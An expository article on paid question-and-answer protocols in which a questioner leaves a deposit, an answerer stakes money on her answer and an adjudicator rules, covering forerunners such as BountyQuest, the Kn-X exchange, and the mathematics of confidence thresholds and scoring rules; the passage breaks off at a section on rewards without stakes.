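# Paid question-and-answer protocols with deposits and a third-party adjudicator

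## Why a true answer is hard to buy

A paid question-and-answer protocol is a set of rules for buying a single answer from a stranger. The questioner (Q) pays for the answer and leaves a deposit, which she gets back only if she later reports, with enough evidence, whether the answer was right. The answerer (A) hands over a stake of her own money with the answer and loses it if the answer turns out to be wrong. The adjudicator (X) holds the money and rules on the evidence. Knuteson (2016) describes this scheme in *Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange*. His main example is a sale between two scientists, but he also has in mind police forces, which get some tips for free and pay large bounties for others, with little in between.

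Paid question-and-answer protocols fall under game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and mechanism design, which looks for rules that would lead self-interested people to a desired result. The goal here is for people to be able to sell what they know to those who need it, without making it profitable to pretend to know.

### The disclosure problem

A buyer can't inspect information before paying for it, as he could a used car, because once he has inspected it he already has it. Arrow (1962) gave the standard statement of this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*: "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has acquired it for free. Economists call this the disclosure problem, or Arrow's information paradox.

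Knuteson illustrates the problem with a story. Scientist A has found an unpublished property of a certain molecule. She hears that Scientist Q, who has spent years on a cure for a rare disease, could use it. The two work in different fields, have never met and know nobody in common. A wants $100,000, and Q would happily pay that for information likely to complete her research. But Q first wants some assurance that the information is accurate and useful. A can provide that only by revealing the information, after which Q has no reason to pay. Both can see this in advance, so A never contacts Q, and the cure arrives fifteen years late.

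Arrow also considered that a buyer might instead offer the average value that information of that kind has had in the past. Suppose half the tips are worth $100,000 to Q and the other half are worth nothing. If Q cannot tell them apart, she will pay at most $50,000 for any of them. A seller who could make $70,000 by using a good tip herself will then keep it. The share of good tips on the market drops below half, which lowers the price Q is willing to pay. *Conditional Recall* (2025) restates the paradox with this outcome, in which buyers pay the average price and sellers of high-value information leave.

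The same paper sketches a solution with the example of a person who sells secrets to the KGB. The KGB pays before checking the information, for instance through an intermediary, and keeps the seller in custody while it checks. If the information holds up, the seller keeps the money and goes free. Her freedom works as a crude deposit, because she badly wants it back and would lose more by selling a false secret than she would gain from the sale. A deposit of money gives the seller the same incentive without holding her in custody.

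Arrow described a further difficulty that stakes and deposits do not solve. A buyer can copy information at almost no cost and resell it, so the original seller may make only one sale. Strong property rights would help with both difficulties, since A could then show Q the molecule and still charge her for using it. Arrow thought the law could provide such rights only in part, because using information in production reveals some of it, employees carry it from firm to firm, and it is hard to define one item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

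### Bounties, contracts and reputation

The simplest thing Q could do is offer a bounty of $100,000 to the first person who names a molecule that works. Suppose A has a probability p of being right, the reward is w, and she values the time and trouble of sending in an answer at c. On average she gains p × w − c by entering, which is positive whenever p is above c/w. If she values the effort of writing an e-mail at ten dollars, any chance above one in ten thousand is enough. Knuteson writes in a footnote that a person who can be rewarded but not penalised has a reason to enter every transaction she can, "whether or not she knows anything."

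Wrong guesses do more harm the longer they take to check. If Q can test a molecule in an afternoon, they are a nuisance, but if each test takes three months, two hundred entries are nearly useless to her even when the right one is among them, because she can't tell a guess from a discovery without testing it. Requiring a stake helps before Q runs any test, since people who doubt their own answers stay away. The bounty also puts A at risk, because she has to send in her molecule before she is paid, and Q can then report that it failed and keep using it.

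Q and A could instead sign a contract that pays A if the molecule works, but Knuteson objects that such contracts "can be expensive to construct, monitor, and enforce." Somebody has to define "works", A has to find out what happened in Q's laboratory, and if Q reports a failure, A's remedy is to sue a stranger. A lawyer's fee would be too much for a $100 question, which is the price in his worked figures for the protocol, though it might be worth paying in his example of a $100,000 sale.

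Reputation can replace a contract where the seller expects to sell again or where the two sides have acquaintances in common. A and Q have no acquaintances in common, and A may make only one discovery of this sort in her life. Knuteson also avoids relying on reputation because it makes people careful about what they say. He keeps Q and A anonymous to each other, so that Q can ask without looking ignorant and A can answer without worrying about giving offence. Since neither has a reputation at stake, money has to supply the whole incentive.

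### The terms of the game

In escrow, a third party holds money until an agreed event occurs. Here, Q leaves $100,000 with X, who passes it to A once the molecule has worked. The loser of a wager would rather not pay, so X holds the money in advance and nobody has to collect it from them. Someone must still decide whether the molecule has worked, so X also needs the power to rule on that.

A party's payoff is its gains minus its losses under a given outcome. If A spends $5,000 writing up her result and sells it for $100,000, her payoff is $95,000.

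An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party would do better by changing only her own choice. The silence between the two scientists is an equilibrium. A gains nothing by speaking if Q pays nothing for what she has already heard, and Q gains nothing by offering money if A is not going to speak. Both would be better off with a sale, but neither can bring it about alone.

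Rules are incentive-compatible when honest behaviour gives each party at least as much as anything else she could do. If a wrong answer costs A $50 and staying out costs her nothing, she does best to stay out when she knows her answer is false. The formal definition usually depends on what the party believes. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026), a model of a buyer who deals with two sellers in turn, counts a contract as incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is optimal for the buyer "given his beliefs". This matters for a question-and-answer protocol because A has no reason to take part if she believes the adjudicator is corrupt, even if the adjudicator is honest and the rules are well designed.

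### Three forerunners

The parts of the scheme are older than Knuteson's paper. In the 1990s and early 2000s, several people tried to tie money to whether statements were true, and they differed on who should pay, who should risk a loss and who should judge.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that patrons of science often know what an answer would be worth to them without knowing who could find it or how. His *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* (1993) proposed funding research in such cases through an "information prize". The patron picks a question, such as how far the sea will rise at a given rate of greenhouse emissions, and lists the possible answers. She then puts money into an automatic "dumb broker", which trades assets that pay out only if a particular answer proves right.

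Suppose each such asset pays $1 if a claim is true, and the broker sells the first for 30 cents, the second for 40 and the third for 50. A researcher with good evidence for the claim buys all three for $1.20. If the judges confirm the claim, she collects $3, and if they reject it, she loses her $1.20. Her purchases also raise the price, which anyone can read as a rough probability that the claim is true. Hanson uses "answering" a question to mean changing the patron's probabilities in this way.

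The patron sets in advance the most she will pay and how and when judges will rule, while the traders risk their own money. Hanson hoped the judges would seldom have to rule. They are "just there as a threat, to keep the market traders honest", and he wanted traders to have a reason to close their positions before the judges met. He saw betting law as the major obstacle, since most of the world prohibited trade in such assets.

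Scientist Q faces another obstacle. An information prize needs its list of possible answers at the start, and she does not know which molecule to put on it. She could use the price to judge how likely a candidate was, but only once somebody had named it. Hanson points out that researchers who have finished trading want to publicise their results, because that moves the price their way, but Q wanted to pay someone to name the molecule.

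The inventor Michael Rossides came closer to the idea of a stake behind an individual answer. His patent, *Communications system using bets* (Rossides, 1996), covers a computer network on which people back ordinary statements, such as a claim in an article or an advertisement, with bets. He argues that a bet penalises faked knowledge. He imagines a Senator who boasts that his old college basketball team is ten times better than its next opponent, but privately thinks the teams are even. A constituent asks him to lay odds. If the Senator claims better than an even chance and bets on it, he expects to lose money, so he has a reason to give the odds he really believes.

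Rossides calls one version a guarantee. The person making the statement puts up a sum and, if the statement proves false, pays it to whoever accepted the guarantee. The person accepting risks nothing. Each side reports the outcome. If the reports match, the bet is settled. Otherwise, either side can call in a human judge.

The guarantee also has a free-entry problem, this time among the people who accept it. In a later patent Rossides notes that if accepting costs nothing, people will accept every guarantee in the hope of a windfall, without intending to test the statement. He therefore adds an acceptance fee, which may go to the maker of the statement or to a third party. The claims of the patent that Rossides (1998) obtained under the same title include both the fee and a separate account to receive it. The guarantee doesn't set a price for the answer. Its maker risks money and gains credibility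 and, at most, the fee, which suits an advertiser better than a scientist with something to sell. The forfeited sum goes to the person who accepted the guarantee, so that person profits from a finding of "false" whether or not the finding is correct.

BountyQuest, a Boston company that opened in October 2000, was an actual market for evidence about whether patents were valid. The patent attorney Charles Cella founded it, and its investors included Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. It offered "large cash rewards", according to a launch notice on the Foresight Institute's site. A patent is invalid if someone had already published the invention, but such earlier publications (prior art) can go unnoticed in an old thesis or trade journal.

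Nancy Lambert, an information analyst at Chevron, described BountyQuest's rules in Information Today in January 2001. The poster, a company or person seeking the evidence, put a bounty of at least $10,000 into escrow and paid a $2,500 posting fee. If a hunter won, the poster also owed BountyQuest 40 per cent of the bounty, so a successful question cost at least $16,500. Hunters risked only their time and search costs. The first to submit a single document that matched the whole patent won the bounty. The poster rated the entries, and BountyQuest audited the ratings and made the final decision.

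These rules gave the poster a reason to reject good evidence. Roy Zimmermann, a patent searcher whose comments Lambert printed, feared that a poster might quibble over a document and then use it in court anyway. BountyQuest had the opposite incentive, since it collected its 40 per cent only when a hunter won.

The early results were nonetheless good. Four of the first 19 bounties to expire had winners, about 21 per cent, while the company had expected 5 per cent, according to Information Today. Lambert found in *BountyQuest Revisited* (Information Today, 2001) that none of the first five winners was a patent specialist and that three of them sent in their own or their companies' publications. Like Scientist A, they were strangers who already had the answer.

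Free entry also brought in poor answers. O'Reilly had offered $10,000 for prior art against Amazon's patent on one-click ordering, and the thirty submissions included a *Doonesbury* cartoon, an episode of *Cheers* in which a regular orders beer with one gesture, and a *Star Trek* captain getting tea from a machine. No entry met the terms of the bounty. O'Reilly told Salon (*Losing the war on patents*, 2002) that he had worked through two big binders of material, made the final decision himself, and paid out although BountyQuest's patent lawyers saw nothing definitive. Three hunters shared the money because the questioner, who was in effect judging his own question, happened to be generous.

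Salon reported that by early 2002 only about 20 BountyQuest contests had produced winners and three were still open. Patent lawyers preferred experts they already knew. Greg Aharonian, a rival searcher, said that professionals usually charged less, and that anyone holding a really damaging document could sell it directly to the companies concerned. BountyQuest's best-known find, against two music-sampling patents, never came up when Amazon and another defendant settled the case. Techdirt's *BountyLess* (April 2003) relayed a report that BountyQuest's website was down and its phones were disconnected. None of these accounts attributes the failure to guessing or crooked verdicts. BountyQuest ran out of people willing to pay for answers, and requiring deposits from the hunters would not have changed that.

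## How the three-party protocol works

Scientists Q and A first agree on a question. In Knuteson's example, it is "What molecule will enable the following reaction?", with a couple of paragraphs of details. Agreeing on the question ensures that Q will have a use for a correct answer. A can agree to it without revealing any of the answer, which avoids the disclosure problem. Q knows what kind of information she is buying, and A's stake gives her some assurance that it is accurate.

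They also agree on what kind of answer counts, here "a molecule, fully specified in its structure". This rule stops A from collecting money for a true but useless answer. In *The Solution to Science's Replication Crisis*, Knuteson (2016) imagines A replying that the molecule resembles one found in the excrement of some insects. X decides whether an answer is of the agreed kind. If it isn't, A loses money, but Knuteson doesn't say how much, or whether Q gets her payment back.

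The settlement date is the day by which Q must show X whether the answer was right. It prevents Q from leaving A's stake locked up indefinitely. The date has to allow enough time for a proper test. If testing the molecule takes three months and the date is six weeks away, Q would lose her deposit and A would lose her reward.

Both sides then pay X before Q sees the answer, so that nobody has to collect the money later. Q gives X the price of the answer and her deposit, and A gives X her stake and the answer.

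X passes the answer to Q without telling either scientist who the other is, so reputation and good manners don't influence the answer.

Q now tests the molecule and reports the result to X, with evidence. Her deposit gives her a reason to do so. Q does the testing because X, whom Knuteson describes as "generally competent but not omniscient", lacks the means to test molecules, and A would always report that her own molecule had worked. The protocol therefore suits only questions whose answers Q can eventually check.

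X rules on Q's evidence, which must be convincing beyond reasonable doubt. This standard is meant to stop Q from recovering her deposit with an invented result. It applies whether she reports success or failure, so if her evidence merely suggests that the molecule failed, X treats the question as unsettled and Q loses her deposit.

Finally, X pays out the money. Q pays the same price for a right answer as for a wrong one, so she gains nothing by calling a right answer wrong. X takes the same fee in every case, so no ruling earns X more than another, though somebody could still offer X a bribe. Any money left over goes to charity, by which Knuteson means anyone other than Q, A and X.

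### The money in Knuteson's example

In Knuteson's example, Q pays $100 for the answer and leaves a $100 deposit, and A puts up a $50 stake. X receives $250 in total and keeps $50 as a fee.

| | Answer shown right | Answer shown wrong | Not settled in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X pays Q | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| X pays A | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| X keeps | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| X pays charity | $0 | $100 | $150 |
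| **Total** | **$250** | **$250** | **$250** |
| Q's net result | −$100 | −$100 | −$200 |
| A's net result | +$50 | −$50 | $0 |
| X's net result | +$50 | +$50 | +$50 |
| Charity's net result | $0 | +$100 | +$150 |

A has as much to lose as to gain, so on average she profits only if she is more likely to be right than wrong. Knuteson writes that she should be "pretty sure".

Once Q has the answer, she can affect only whether she gets her deposit back. She will report if putting the evidence together costs her less than $100. The scientist in the story was going to test the molecule anyway, so her only extra work is writing up the result for X. Someone who asked out of curiosity and would have to pay a laboratory $500 to test the molecule would do better to forfeit the deposit. Knuteson notes that the deposit has to be large enough to make Q report but not so large that it deters her from asking.

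Q might also be unable to tell whether the molecule works. She could then gain $100 by inventing a result. A false report of failure would probably be easier to support, since any botched experiment produces a failure. Knuteson relies on X to catch invented results, arguing that X's future business depends on judging evidence fairly.

If Q says nothing, A gets her $50 stake back but no reward, which is lucky for her only if her answer was wrong. If it was right, she can do nothing, because Knuteson's rules don't let her present her own evidence to X. So however sure A is of her chemistry, she also has to judge whether Q, an anonymous stranger, will bother to report.

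The numbers do not scale up neatly to the sale in the story. If every sum were a thousand times larger, Q would pay $100,000 for the answer, but A, who wanted $100,000, would receive only half, and X would take the rest. Knuteson says that he chose the even split for convenience, and a broker could presumably accept a smaller share of a large sale. The stake is harder to reduce because it discourages A from guessing. At this scale it would be $50,000, and a scientist who had the right molecule but no savings could not take part.

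Andresen (2011) had already proposed that ClearCoin, a bitcoin escrow service, give disputed money to charity. A buyer, Alice, would put coins into escrow, and they would go to charity if she never released them to the seller, Bob. Alice could not get her money back by cheating Bob, and Bob would not be paid unless he completed the trade. Andresen conceded that each still had a weak reason to cheat if they would rather the charity had the coins. Alice also lost nothing by failing to release the coins, since she could not get them back either way. Knuteson's deposit addresses this because Q loses $100 if she stays silent, and his adjudicator checks what she reports.

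### A test agreed in advance

The charity is needed only because Q helps decide whether A was right. Knuteson also describes a simpler version for cases where she does not. Q writes a checking procedure that X can easily follow, and all three parties agree to it before A answers. X then uses it to check the answer.

Suppose Q wants the prime factors of a 200-digit number. Finding them may be extremely hard, but X can quickly check an answer by multiplying the factors and confirming that each is prime. X doesn't need a report from Q, so Q gets her $100 deposit back at once and $150 remains. If the factors are right, A receives $100 and X keeps $50. If they are wrong, Q gets her remaining $100 back and X takes the $50 fee out of A's stake. A and X end up with the same amounts as before, but Q now loses only time if the answer is wrong.

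Nothing is left over for charity because A's stake happens to equal X's fee. If A had staked $30, X would have only $80 left for Q after taking the fee on a wrong answer. If A had staked $80, $30 would remain after Q's refund. If that $30 went to Q, she would profit from wrong answers and have a reason to write tests that good answers fail.

Even with equal sums, A should read the test as carefully as the question. If the test requires a molecule that gives a yield of at least 50 per cent and hers gives 48, she loses her stake, while Q gets a full refund and still learns of a molecule that almost works. Under the main version of the protocol, Q would at least have paid for the answer.

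Few research questions have such an easy test. In Knuteson's example, somebody has to run the reaction, and if X could do that reliably, there would be little need for Q's report.

### Kn-X and the replication crisis

In April 2008, shortly before Lehman Brothers collapsed, Knuteson left the physics faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a hedge fund in Manhattan. *Figuring out a handshake* (Knuteson, 2017), an article for Physics World, describes what he learned there about incentives. People who manage other people's money gain a lot when their bets succeed, lose comparatively little when they fail, and draw a salary in the meantime.

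He thinks academics are in much the same position. Papers and citations bring them grants and promotions, while the penalties for being wrong are "often comparatively fuzzy and distant". He blames this for science's replication crisis, in which researchers have repeated many published studies and failed to get the same results. Knuteson concluded that scientists did not sell what they learned because they lacked a way to do it. He then built one, a for-profit online exchange called Kn-X (pronounced "connects"). It used an extended version of the protocol, which he had applied to patent.

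*The Solution to Science's Replication Crisis* makes the largest claim for the idea. It describes a drug company that spends a year and a million dollars following up a journal article before realising that the findings are basically wrong. Knuteson argues that such a company could first spend "ten days and ten thousand dollars" asking a few questions of people who would lose money if they misled it. He calls the trade in answers "capitalist science" and the present system, in which taxpayers fund research and anyone may read the results, "socialist science". In *Capitalist Science*, Knuteson (2011) had used "capitalist science" for a different plan, in which private investors would fund basic research and profit from the resulting technologies. He later described that plan as a hybrid of the two systems.

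He expects researchers to sell their valuable results and publish the shakier ones, because journals don't fine authors for errors. He predicts that publicly funded science would gradually become irrelevant, but thinks it would be irresponsible to cut its funding before the new market had produced results. He has little faith in gentler reforms. He pushed for open data and code in particle physics for many years and concluded that the incentives were too misaligned for it to work.

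This forecast is hard to reconcile with the claim that selling findings would solve the crisis. If the best results go to paying customers and the doubtful ones go to journals, the published literature will become less reliable. That might benefit the drug company, but it would hurt doctors and students who read the journals. The original paper on the protocol made a much more modest claim, proposing it for "a small subset of information exchange".

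A stake would also probably not make researchers much more careful unless it was large. Suppose A is 80 per cent sure of a result and could settle the matter by repeating her experiment. If her stake is $50, avoiding the one-in-five chance of losing it is worth $10 to her, which will not buy much laboratory time. A stake of $50,000 would justify spending up to $10,000 on the check, but few researchers could afford to put up that much for each result they wanted to sell.

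### Replies on Gelman's blog

The Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman introduced the proposal to his blog's readers in June 2017, in a post titled *Capitalist science*. He found it interesting but didn't think it would work for his own research, which is "interpretive and descriptive without many true/false claims". A study of why people vote as they do, for example, may be illuminating or misleading without containing any statement that X could rule on. Knuteson's protocol lets Q ask open questions as well as true-or-false ones, but somebody must eventually be able to mark the answers right or wrong.

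One reader, who signed as "mark k" and worked in the pharmaceutical industry, objected to Knuteson's example of a suitable question, which was whether a chemical binds to a particular target. He said that this doesn't take long to find out, and that it is usually harder to know whether the chemical's effect comes from that binding. His company had never spent a year on something it could have disproved in ten days, though it had spent about a year on things it could have disproved in six months.

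The same reader also said that drug companies will pursue a lead with a 5 or 10 per cent chance of success, so he expected the academics to be the more cautious side of any sale. On the terms of the $100 example, a researcher who is 10 per cent sure of a lead would lose $40 on average by selling it. She would therefore keep it to herself, even though the company would want to hear it.

Several readers objected that only the buyer sees the answer. Kyle MacDonald looked at half a dozen questions on Kn-X, found them very specific to particular applications, and thought the format suited them. But he presumed that Knuteson would not want the structure of DNA kept behind a paywall. Keith O'Rourke suggested "A la carte consulting" as a better name than capitalist science. Secrecy matters especially for replication. If a company buys an answer based on a published finding and finds that it is false,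 the seller loses her stake, but the article stays in the journal and the next company can make the same mistake.

A reader called Erik predicted that people would sell answers through shell companies and fold them if the answers proved wrong. That would defeat a contract under which the seller pays damages later, but here A pays her stake before Q sees the answer, so she can't recover it by folding the company. The shell does protect her from any claim beyond the stake, such as one for the million dollars Q spent following her advice. Another reader saw a weakness in the escrow. Kn-X handled payments through PayPal, so a buyer could read the answer and then reverse the payment, keeping the information without paying for it.

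Erik also doubted that buyers always want the truth, citing tobacco companies paying for evidence that smoking is harmless. Knuteson concedes in a footnote that motives outside the protocol may lead A to give a false answer or Q to lie about one, and that his rules reduce this problem without removing it.

Payment may also take a long time. The reader jrkrideau remarked that physicists took roughly 45 years to confirm the Higgs boson, and that a researcher might die of old age before the money left escrow. A settlement date limits the wait, but if it comes before the evidence does, A earns nothing for being right. If the date is distant, the payment loses value while she waits. Suppose money can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere and the escrow account pays no interest. If A has to wait more than about 14 years, the $100 she collects for a right answer is worth less than her $50 stake, so she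 loses by answering even if she is certain.

### Prediction markets and the fate of Kn-X

Gelman mentioned that other people were trying to set up prediction markets for scientific papers, in which traders bet on claims much as in Hanson's information prizes. Knuteson gave two reasons for choosing a different design. Prediction market prices are public, and the people he had spoken to in industry were more willing to pay for information that others would not automatically see. Prediction markets also deal mostly with true-or-false claims, and people liked being able to ask a wider range of questions. One reader replied that public prices were the most important part, and that the government should subsidise the markets if public prices put buyers off.

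Something close to that happened two years later. In August 2019, *Replication Markets*, part of a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began to collect forecasts on 3,000 social science studies. A participant's account, *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It*, describes ten rounds of about 300 studies, each with a week of surveys and two weeks of trading. The prize money was about $200,000, or $67 a study, and the organisers planned to replicate 250 of the studies. The average market forecast was a 54 per cent chance of replication. The forecasts didn't depend on demand from private buyers, which helps with the problem of withheld knowledge. But the traders, like Hanson's, could only judge answers that somebody had already proposed.

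It is unclear whether Kn-X still operates. The latest sign of it is the June 2017 discussion on Gelman's blog, and neither a trading record nor a notice of closure has turned up. The replication crisis continued after that discussion. *Drowning in junk science* (2025), an April post on the same blog, includes a contributor's doubt that any one solution would suit every field. That the crisis continued is only weak evidence against the protocol, since there is no sign that scientists ever used it on a large scale. Without a trading record, nobody outside the exchange can tell how many answers it sold or how often X rejected a questioner's evidence.

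## When the answerer gains by answering truthfully

How sure Scientist A must be before answering pays depends on the reward and the stake, so Knuteson's "pretty sure" has an exact value.

Let w be the reward for a right answer, s the stake that A loses on a wrong one, and p the probability she gives to being right. If Q is certain to report, A's average gain from answering is p × w − (1 − p) × s. Staying out earns her nothing, so answering pays when

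p > s / (w + s).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. With a reward and a stake of $50 each, the threshold is 50 per cent. If Q wants answers only from people who are at least 90 per cent sure and keeps the reward at $50, she needs a stake of $450, since 450/500 is 90 per cent. A 99 per cent threshold would need a stake of $4,950. Q could also reach 90 per cent by keeping the stake at $50 and cutting the reward to about $5.56, but few people would write up a discovery for that amount.

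Q may also fail to report, in which case A gets her stake back but no reward. This makes answering less profitable, but it doesn't change the threshold if Q is equally likely to report right and wrong answers. If Q is less likely to report wrong answers, the threshold falls. Suppose X suspects botched experiments, so that Q manages to prove 90 per cent of successes but only 45 per cent of failures. With a $50 reward and a $50 stake, A then gains by answering whenever she is more than one-third sure.

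### Research and the choice of an answer

A may also have to spend k on research before she can answer. If Q is sure to report, the research is worth paying for only if A expects p to exceed (s + k)/(w + s), which is 70 per cent for $20 of research on the $50 terms. If the research costs more than $50, A loses money even when she is right.

But once she has spent the $20, it no longer affects her decision. Suppose she expected to end up 75 per cent sure, but the results leave her only 55 per cent sure. Answering now earns her $5 on average and staying out earns nothing, so she answers. Research costs reduce the number of people who start, but Q still can't assume an answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

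The terms also determine how much A will pay to check a molecule she already has in mind. If she would answer anyway, a conclusive check saves her the stake when she is wrong, so it is worth (1 − p) × s. If she would otherwise stay out, the check lets her collect the reward when she is right, so it is worth p × w. The check is worth most when she is at the threshold, where its value is $25 on the $50 terms and $45 if the stake is $450. A will never pay more than the $50 reward for a check, however large the stake, so Q has to raise the reward to get her to run an experiment that costs more.

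Suppose A has three candidate molecules and gives them chances of 55, 30 and 15 per cent. Her average gain from naming a molecule is its probability times $100, minus $50, so she would gain $5 by naming the most likely one and lose $20 or $35 by naming one of the others. She therefore names the most likely, provided that Q would find all three equally easy to test. If some are easier to test than others, A may prefer a worse answer. For example, a molecule with a 60 per cent chance of working is worth $4 to her if Q would produce convincing evidence only 40 per cent of the time, while one with a 55 per cent chance is worth $4.50 if Q would do so 90 per cent of the time.

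### Asking for a probability

When A answers, Q learns only that A's confidence is above the threshold, so she cannot tell a hunch at 51 per cent from a result that A has repeated ten times.

Q could learn more about A's confidence by offering her a choice of terms. Suppose A may decline to answer, answer for the usual $50 reward against a $50 stake, or answer for a $60 reward against a $140 stake. The larger stake earns her more on average only if she is more than 90 per cent sure. Her choice therefore shows whether her confidence is below 50 per cent, between 50 and 90, or above 90. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, worked out payments of this kind for crowdsourcing, in which a requester pays many people online to do small tasks such as labelling photographs. Their workers marked answers with phrases such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure", and the answers they marked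 with more confidence were more often correct.

Q can use a scoring rule to elicit p itself. A states a probability along with her answer, and the payments are set so that she does best by stating the probability she believes. The best-known scoring rule, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Q can't use it unchanged, because A could give water as her answer, state that it has zero chance of working, and get a perfect score. A rule for buying answers also has to pay more to people who are more likely to be right.

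Under the following payment rule, the answerer, A, maximises her expected gain by stating her true confidence in her answer. She states a probability q that her answer is right, then gains 100q − 50q² dollars if it is right and loses 50q² dollars if it is wrong. At q = 1 she gains or loses $50, as under Knuteson's terms. If she is 70 per cent sure, her expected gain is highest at q = 0.7, where it is $24.50, compared with $20 at q = 1.

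| Probability A states | If right | If wrong | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$37.50 | −$12.50 | +$22.50 |
| 70% | +$45.50 | −$24.50 | +$24.50 |
| 90% | +$49.50 | −$40.50 | +$22.50 |

If the answerer believes the probability is p and states q, her average gain is 50p² − 50(q − p)², so she earns less on average if she states a number higher or lower than the one she believes.

The drawback is that honest answerers gain 50p² on average, so even very unsure people can expect a profit. Someone who is 10 per cent sure gains an average of 50 cents, and Q may have to spend three months testing the answer. Q could restore the 50 per cent threshold by charging a $12.50 entry fee, which equals the average gain of someone who is 50 per cent sure. Q would also be relying on A to know A's own probability to within a few points. Shah and Zhou use only a few confidence levels, partly because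 psychologists have found that people are more comfortable with coarse categories than with exact numbers.

Shah and Zhou also prove that, under any rule with a sharp threshold, the average payment for answering must equal the payment for skipping the question when someone's confidence is exactly at the threshold. Knuteson's terms meet this condition at 50 per cent, as do a stake and reward of $5 each or $5,000 each. The threshold depends only on the ratio between stake and reward, so Q can choose how large to make them.

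### Deliberate lies

The size of the sums matters when A has a reason to mislead Q. Suppose a rival company will pay A if Q wastes a year on the wrong molecule. Let g be this outside gain, and suppose A knows which molecule really works. If Q reports with probability r, and X never rules mistakenly, an honest answer earns A r × w on average. A false one earns her g − r × s. Honesty pays when

r × (w + s) > g.

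If the reward and the stake are $50 each and there is an 80 per cent chance that Q reports, the limit is $80, so A would turn down $70 from the rival but accept $90.

This limit applies only to people who know the right answer. Someone who doesn't know the molecule gives up no reward by lying, so only the stake deters her, and she will lie for anything over $40. Liars can also choose falsehoods that are hard to expose. If Q would confirm the right molecule 80 per cent of the time but disprove a particular false one only 20 per cent of the time, the limit falls from $80 to $50 for an A who knows the answer and from $40 to $10 for one who doesn't.

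Q can raise the limit without changing the threshold by increasing the reward and the stake in proportion. If r is 80 per cent, the two must total more than $1,250 to withstand an outside gain of $1,000. Setting each at about $625 keeps the threshold at 50 per cent, but Q then has to fund a much larger reward. A reward of $125 and a stake of about $1,125 would cost her less, but it would raise the threshold to 90 per cent and require A to deposit the $1,125 from her own money. Q also has to guess at g, since A is unlikely to tell her about the rival's offer.

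Better checking helps only up to a point, because A can lose no more than her stake. If her outside gain is greater than the stake and the reward combined, she does better by lying even if Q is certain to expose her. On the $50 terms, someone who makes $1,000 from misleading Q is still $950 ahead after X takes her stake. Her incentive to lie doesn't depend on how much the lie harms Q.

### Answerers who are poor or cautious

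Large stakes deter more lies, but some honest people can't afford them, and others can afford them but don't want to take the risk.

Suppose A has savings of $500 and will gain $50 if she answers correctly but lose $450 if she is wrong, leaving her with $50. Economists often describe caution about such losses by assuming that people value money by its logarithm, so that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad whether one is rich or poor. On that assumption, A will answer only if she is more than 96 per cent sure, while someone with $10,000 needs to be just over 90 per cent sure. If A is 95 per cent sure, she will not answer, even though answering would earn her $25 on average. The person with $10,000 will answer even when only 92 per cent sure. Caution matters much less if A stands to gain or lose $50, where the same assumption raises her threshold from 50 to about 52.5 per cent.

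Students face a similar choice in exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, because they can avoid the penalty by leaving a question blank. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* describes an experiment with practice questions from an American history test. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, although they knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. A stake may therefore deter people from answering for reasons other than their knowledge or their attitude to risk.

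Students who skip questions don't necessarily do worse. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* (Perrone and Funk, 2016) reports a field experiment with more than 500 microeconomics students at a Spanish university. Each student's final exam had one part with penalties and one without, and the researchers randomly varied which questions carried the penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. Women outscored men on both parts, by more on the part with penalties. One likely reason caution had so little effect on scores is that answering a question near the threshold gains a student almost nothing on average. A would also lose almost nothing by skipping such a question, but Q would lose an answer that might have been right.

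How people are allowed to express doubt also seems to matter. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they think are wrong instead of picking one. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that students left fewer answers blank than under ordinary penalties, and that the difference between men and women was smaller in an exam where ordinary penalties had produced one. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, describes a study that paid people to spread their answers over several options according to how sure they were. Women scored higher than men. These results favour a choice of terms or a scoring rule over a single large stake, because cautious people can then answer with less risk.

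People with no savings could stake money they have just earned. Shah and Zhou designed their payments for crowdsourcing platforms, which don't let requesters fine workers. In one version, a worker starts with a bonus of 10 cents. The requester already knows the answers to three of the questions, but the worker doesn't know which three. The bonus doubles for each of these he gets right, stays the same for each he marks "I'm not sure", and drops to zero if he gets any wrong, so it can reach 80 cents. Each time he answers, he risks his current bonus to gain the same amount, so his threshold for answering is 50 per cent confidence.

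Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only incentive-compatible rule that pays the minimum to a worker who gets every known-answer question he attempts wrong. It also pays guessers less than any other incentive-compatible rule. A worker who guesses between two options on all three questions earns 10 cents on average, but would earn 40 cents if the requester used the same 80-cent budget to pay separately for each right answer.

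Shah and Zhou tried the method in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, including image labelling and speech transcription. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per right answer, 35 could skip questions under the doubling rule, and 35 also stated their confidence. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at similar or lower cost. Skipping left less data, so they also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The votes were usually more accurate when workers could skip, and in many cases the error rate fell by half or more.

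It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the money, because the workers on the fixed rate had no way to skip questions. The "I'm not sure" button alone may have removed many guesses. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that people fully understand a payment rule after working for a few minutes and earning a few cents.

The method would not help Scientist A much. She has one molecule to sell and no earlier earnings to risk, and Q has no similar questions with known answers to mix in with the real one. If a backer lent her the stake and couldn't recover it from her when she was wrong, she would have nothing to lose and could guess freely. The backer would first have to find out whether she knows what she is talking about, which is the problem Q started with.

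### Rewards without stakes

If A risks no money, her threshold is the cost of answering divided by the reward, as with a bounty. A higher reward makes weaker answers worth sending, although it might also pay for more research. Google Answers, a service that ran from 2002 to 2006, let economists study how higher rewards affected the answers.

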